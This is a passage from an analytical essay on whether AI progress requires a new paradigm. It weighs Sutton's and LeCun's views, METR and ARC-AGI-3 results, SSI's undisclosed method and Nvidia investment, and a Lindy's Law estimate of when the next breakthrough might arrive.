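Patel introduces Sutton's position by saying that language models would need a new architecture to learn continually. Sutton, however, describes an agent with four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function, a component that perceives the current situation, and a model of how the world responds. He gives an architecture in the sense of a plan for a whole agent, without specifying the layers in each part. A transformer could serve as any of the four parts.

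JEPA has "architecture" in its name but mainly changes what a network learns to predict. V-JEPA 2 uses transformers both to compress video and to make its predictions. So LeCun could be right that language models are a dead end even if transformers aren't.

"Paradigm" is an even looser term. It can mean the transformer, learning from human text, freezing the weights after training, or deep learning as a whole. Someone who objects to frozen weights would consider TTT-E2E a new paradigm, but Sutton would still consider it a model that predicts text and has no goal.

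### What the scores of 2026 can and can't settle

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the unusually strong claim that language models have made no progress on hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation or reliability.

That view is now hard to defend, at least for planning and reliability. METR, which tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), this was about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its tasks don't give reliable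 measurements beyond 16 hours. To finish tasks that long, a model has to follow a plan and recover from some of its mistakes.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence about generalisation, because a player has to work out the rules of each unfamiliar environment by acting in it. The best score in March was 0.5 per cent, but GPT-6 Astra's results within six months showed that this was not a ceiling.

These results show at most that systems developed by roughly the present methods kept improving, not that the present approach is enough. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained technical work, and neither test measures whether a model retains what it learned a month earlier. A system could do well on both and still frustrate Patel as much as the models he tried in 2025. We also can't credit the scores to an unmodified transformer, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the layer designs of their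 leading models.

The sceptics' predictions also vary in how easily they could be proved wrong. Sutskever said that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out", and that companies might earn huge revenues even after progress stalled. He gave no date for the stall, so a year of rapid progress doesn't contradict him. LeCun's claim is about human-level AI, so no benchmark score can refute it until people agree on what counts as human-level. Patel's forecasts are easier to check because they name a job and a year, but the first is not due until 2028. Amodei's prediction can be tested sooner, since he has named 2026 or 2027 as the likely date for powerful AI, though he allows for an error of a year or two.

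### Investors and SSI's undisclosed method

SSI is the largest known bet on Sutskever's view. He said in November 2025 that it had raised $3 billion. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 to 6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that larger companies use much of their computing to serve customers and divide the rest among many projects, and that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that a new idea works. The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 chips, which he says equal about two of today's.

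In July 2026 Nvidia announced that it would invest in SSI. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that SSI was worth about $32 billion without having released a product or given a public demonstration, and that the agreement should increase its training capacity about tenfold. According to the announcement, Nvidia got a rare look at SSI's secret research before investing.

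Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA* (2026) argues that Nvidia wouldn't have invested $5 billion in SSI without good reason to think its work was promising. The investment is some evidence of that, but Nvidia also sells chips, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) points out that SSI will probably spend the money on them.

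Globes also reported in late August that SSI was about to release its first language model, and that the model apparently updates its weights while reading a document. If true, this would be test-time training in a commercial model. The news of the release came from Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides has invested in SSI, but the technical claims came from unnamed experts and a post by a researcher who said he had used a model from an unnamed company. Xataka notes that nobody outside SSI has official knowledge of the architecture. Confirming the report wouldn't establish whether the model uses new kinds of layers, since TTT-E2E updates its weights with standard transformer parts.

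### How long a new paradigm might take

Most people who think AI needs a new paradigm infer that powerful AI is far away. Scott Alexander challenges that inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He lists the advances that led to current models: neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer perceptrons in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He then asks how long we should expect to wait for another advance as large as the transformer.

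He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb according to which something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Applied here, it concerns the interval between two breakthroughs. Suppose the whole interval lasts $L$ years and we are looking at it from a random point, so that the time already passed is $T = uL$, with $u$ equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The time left is $T(1/u - 1)$. This is more than $t$ years whenever $u$ is less than $T/(T+t)$, and therefore

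$$P(\text{more than } t \text{ further years}) = \frac{T}{T+t}$$

A 25 per cent chance that the wait is already over means a 0.75 probability that it is not, which gives $t = T/3$. The transformer is nine years old and, on Alexander's dates, modern deep learning is 16.

| Chance that the next advance has arrived | As large as the transformer | As large as deep learning |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 years | 5.3 years |
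| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 75% | 27 years | 48 years |
| 90% | 81 years | 144 years |

Alexander emphasizes the first row. Three to five years is about as long as many people expect powerful AI to take without a new paradigm, so the need for one is no reason to dismiss the risk. This conclusion holds against most objections because it requires only that an early breakthrough isn't very unlikely.

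The calculation is much weaker as a forecast, because Alexander chose the list after the fact and the answer depends on which landmark he counts from. The 25 per cent point is eight months away if he starts from step-by-step reasoning in 2024, but about 20 years away if he starts from multi-layer perceptrons. His list also mixes an architecture with methods for training and using models, so there is no clear way to judge whether an advance is "as large as the transformer".

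We can also learn very little from a single unfinished interval, which is why the later rows stretch so far. Someone who applied the rule in 1976, nine years after multi-layer perceptrons, would have got the same 25 per cent point of three years. On Alexander's list, the next landmark came 34 years later. The rule gave a 21 per cent chance of a wait at least that long, so the result didn't refute it, though the rule wasn't much help in predicting the date.

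The rule also counts any equally large advance, but powerful AI might need a particular one, or more than one. If it needed two, and the searches for them were independent, the chance of finding both within three years would be about 6 per cent.

Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the rule implies. Good ideas may get harder to find, but the number of researchers has grown quickly and AI systems will increasingly help them. He therefore calls the estimate a useful upper bound. "Upper bound" is too strong, because the formula leaves a one in four chance of waiting more than 27 years. Alexander also expects laboratories to have proposals ready if language models stop improving. Sutskever is less hopeful about the supply of ideas. He says that scaling drew everyone into the same work and that there are now more companies than ideas.

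A discovery also has to become a working product. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says that developers spent most of that time scaling up, and that a new method could use today's computers immediately. Large computers would help, but developers would still have to find good training settings, write fast software and discover weaknesses that small experiments miss. MiniMax found the weakness of its linear-attention hybrid only at a larger scale, and the hybrid departs much less from the transformer than the designs LeCun or Sutton have in mind.

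Finally, he claims that a new paradigm would start where language models stopped and progress at the same rate, so extrapolating from current progress is the best forecast either way. Lindy's Law doesn't support this claim, because it concerns only when a breakthrough happens. The claim also doesn't fit well with the one large architecture change that researchers have measured. In small experiments, transformers improved faster with added computation than LSTMs did. A successor to the transformer could also improve faster, or it could start behind mature language models and take years to catch up.
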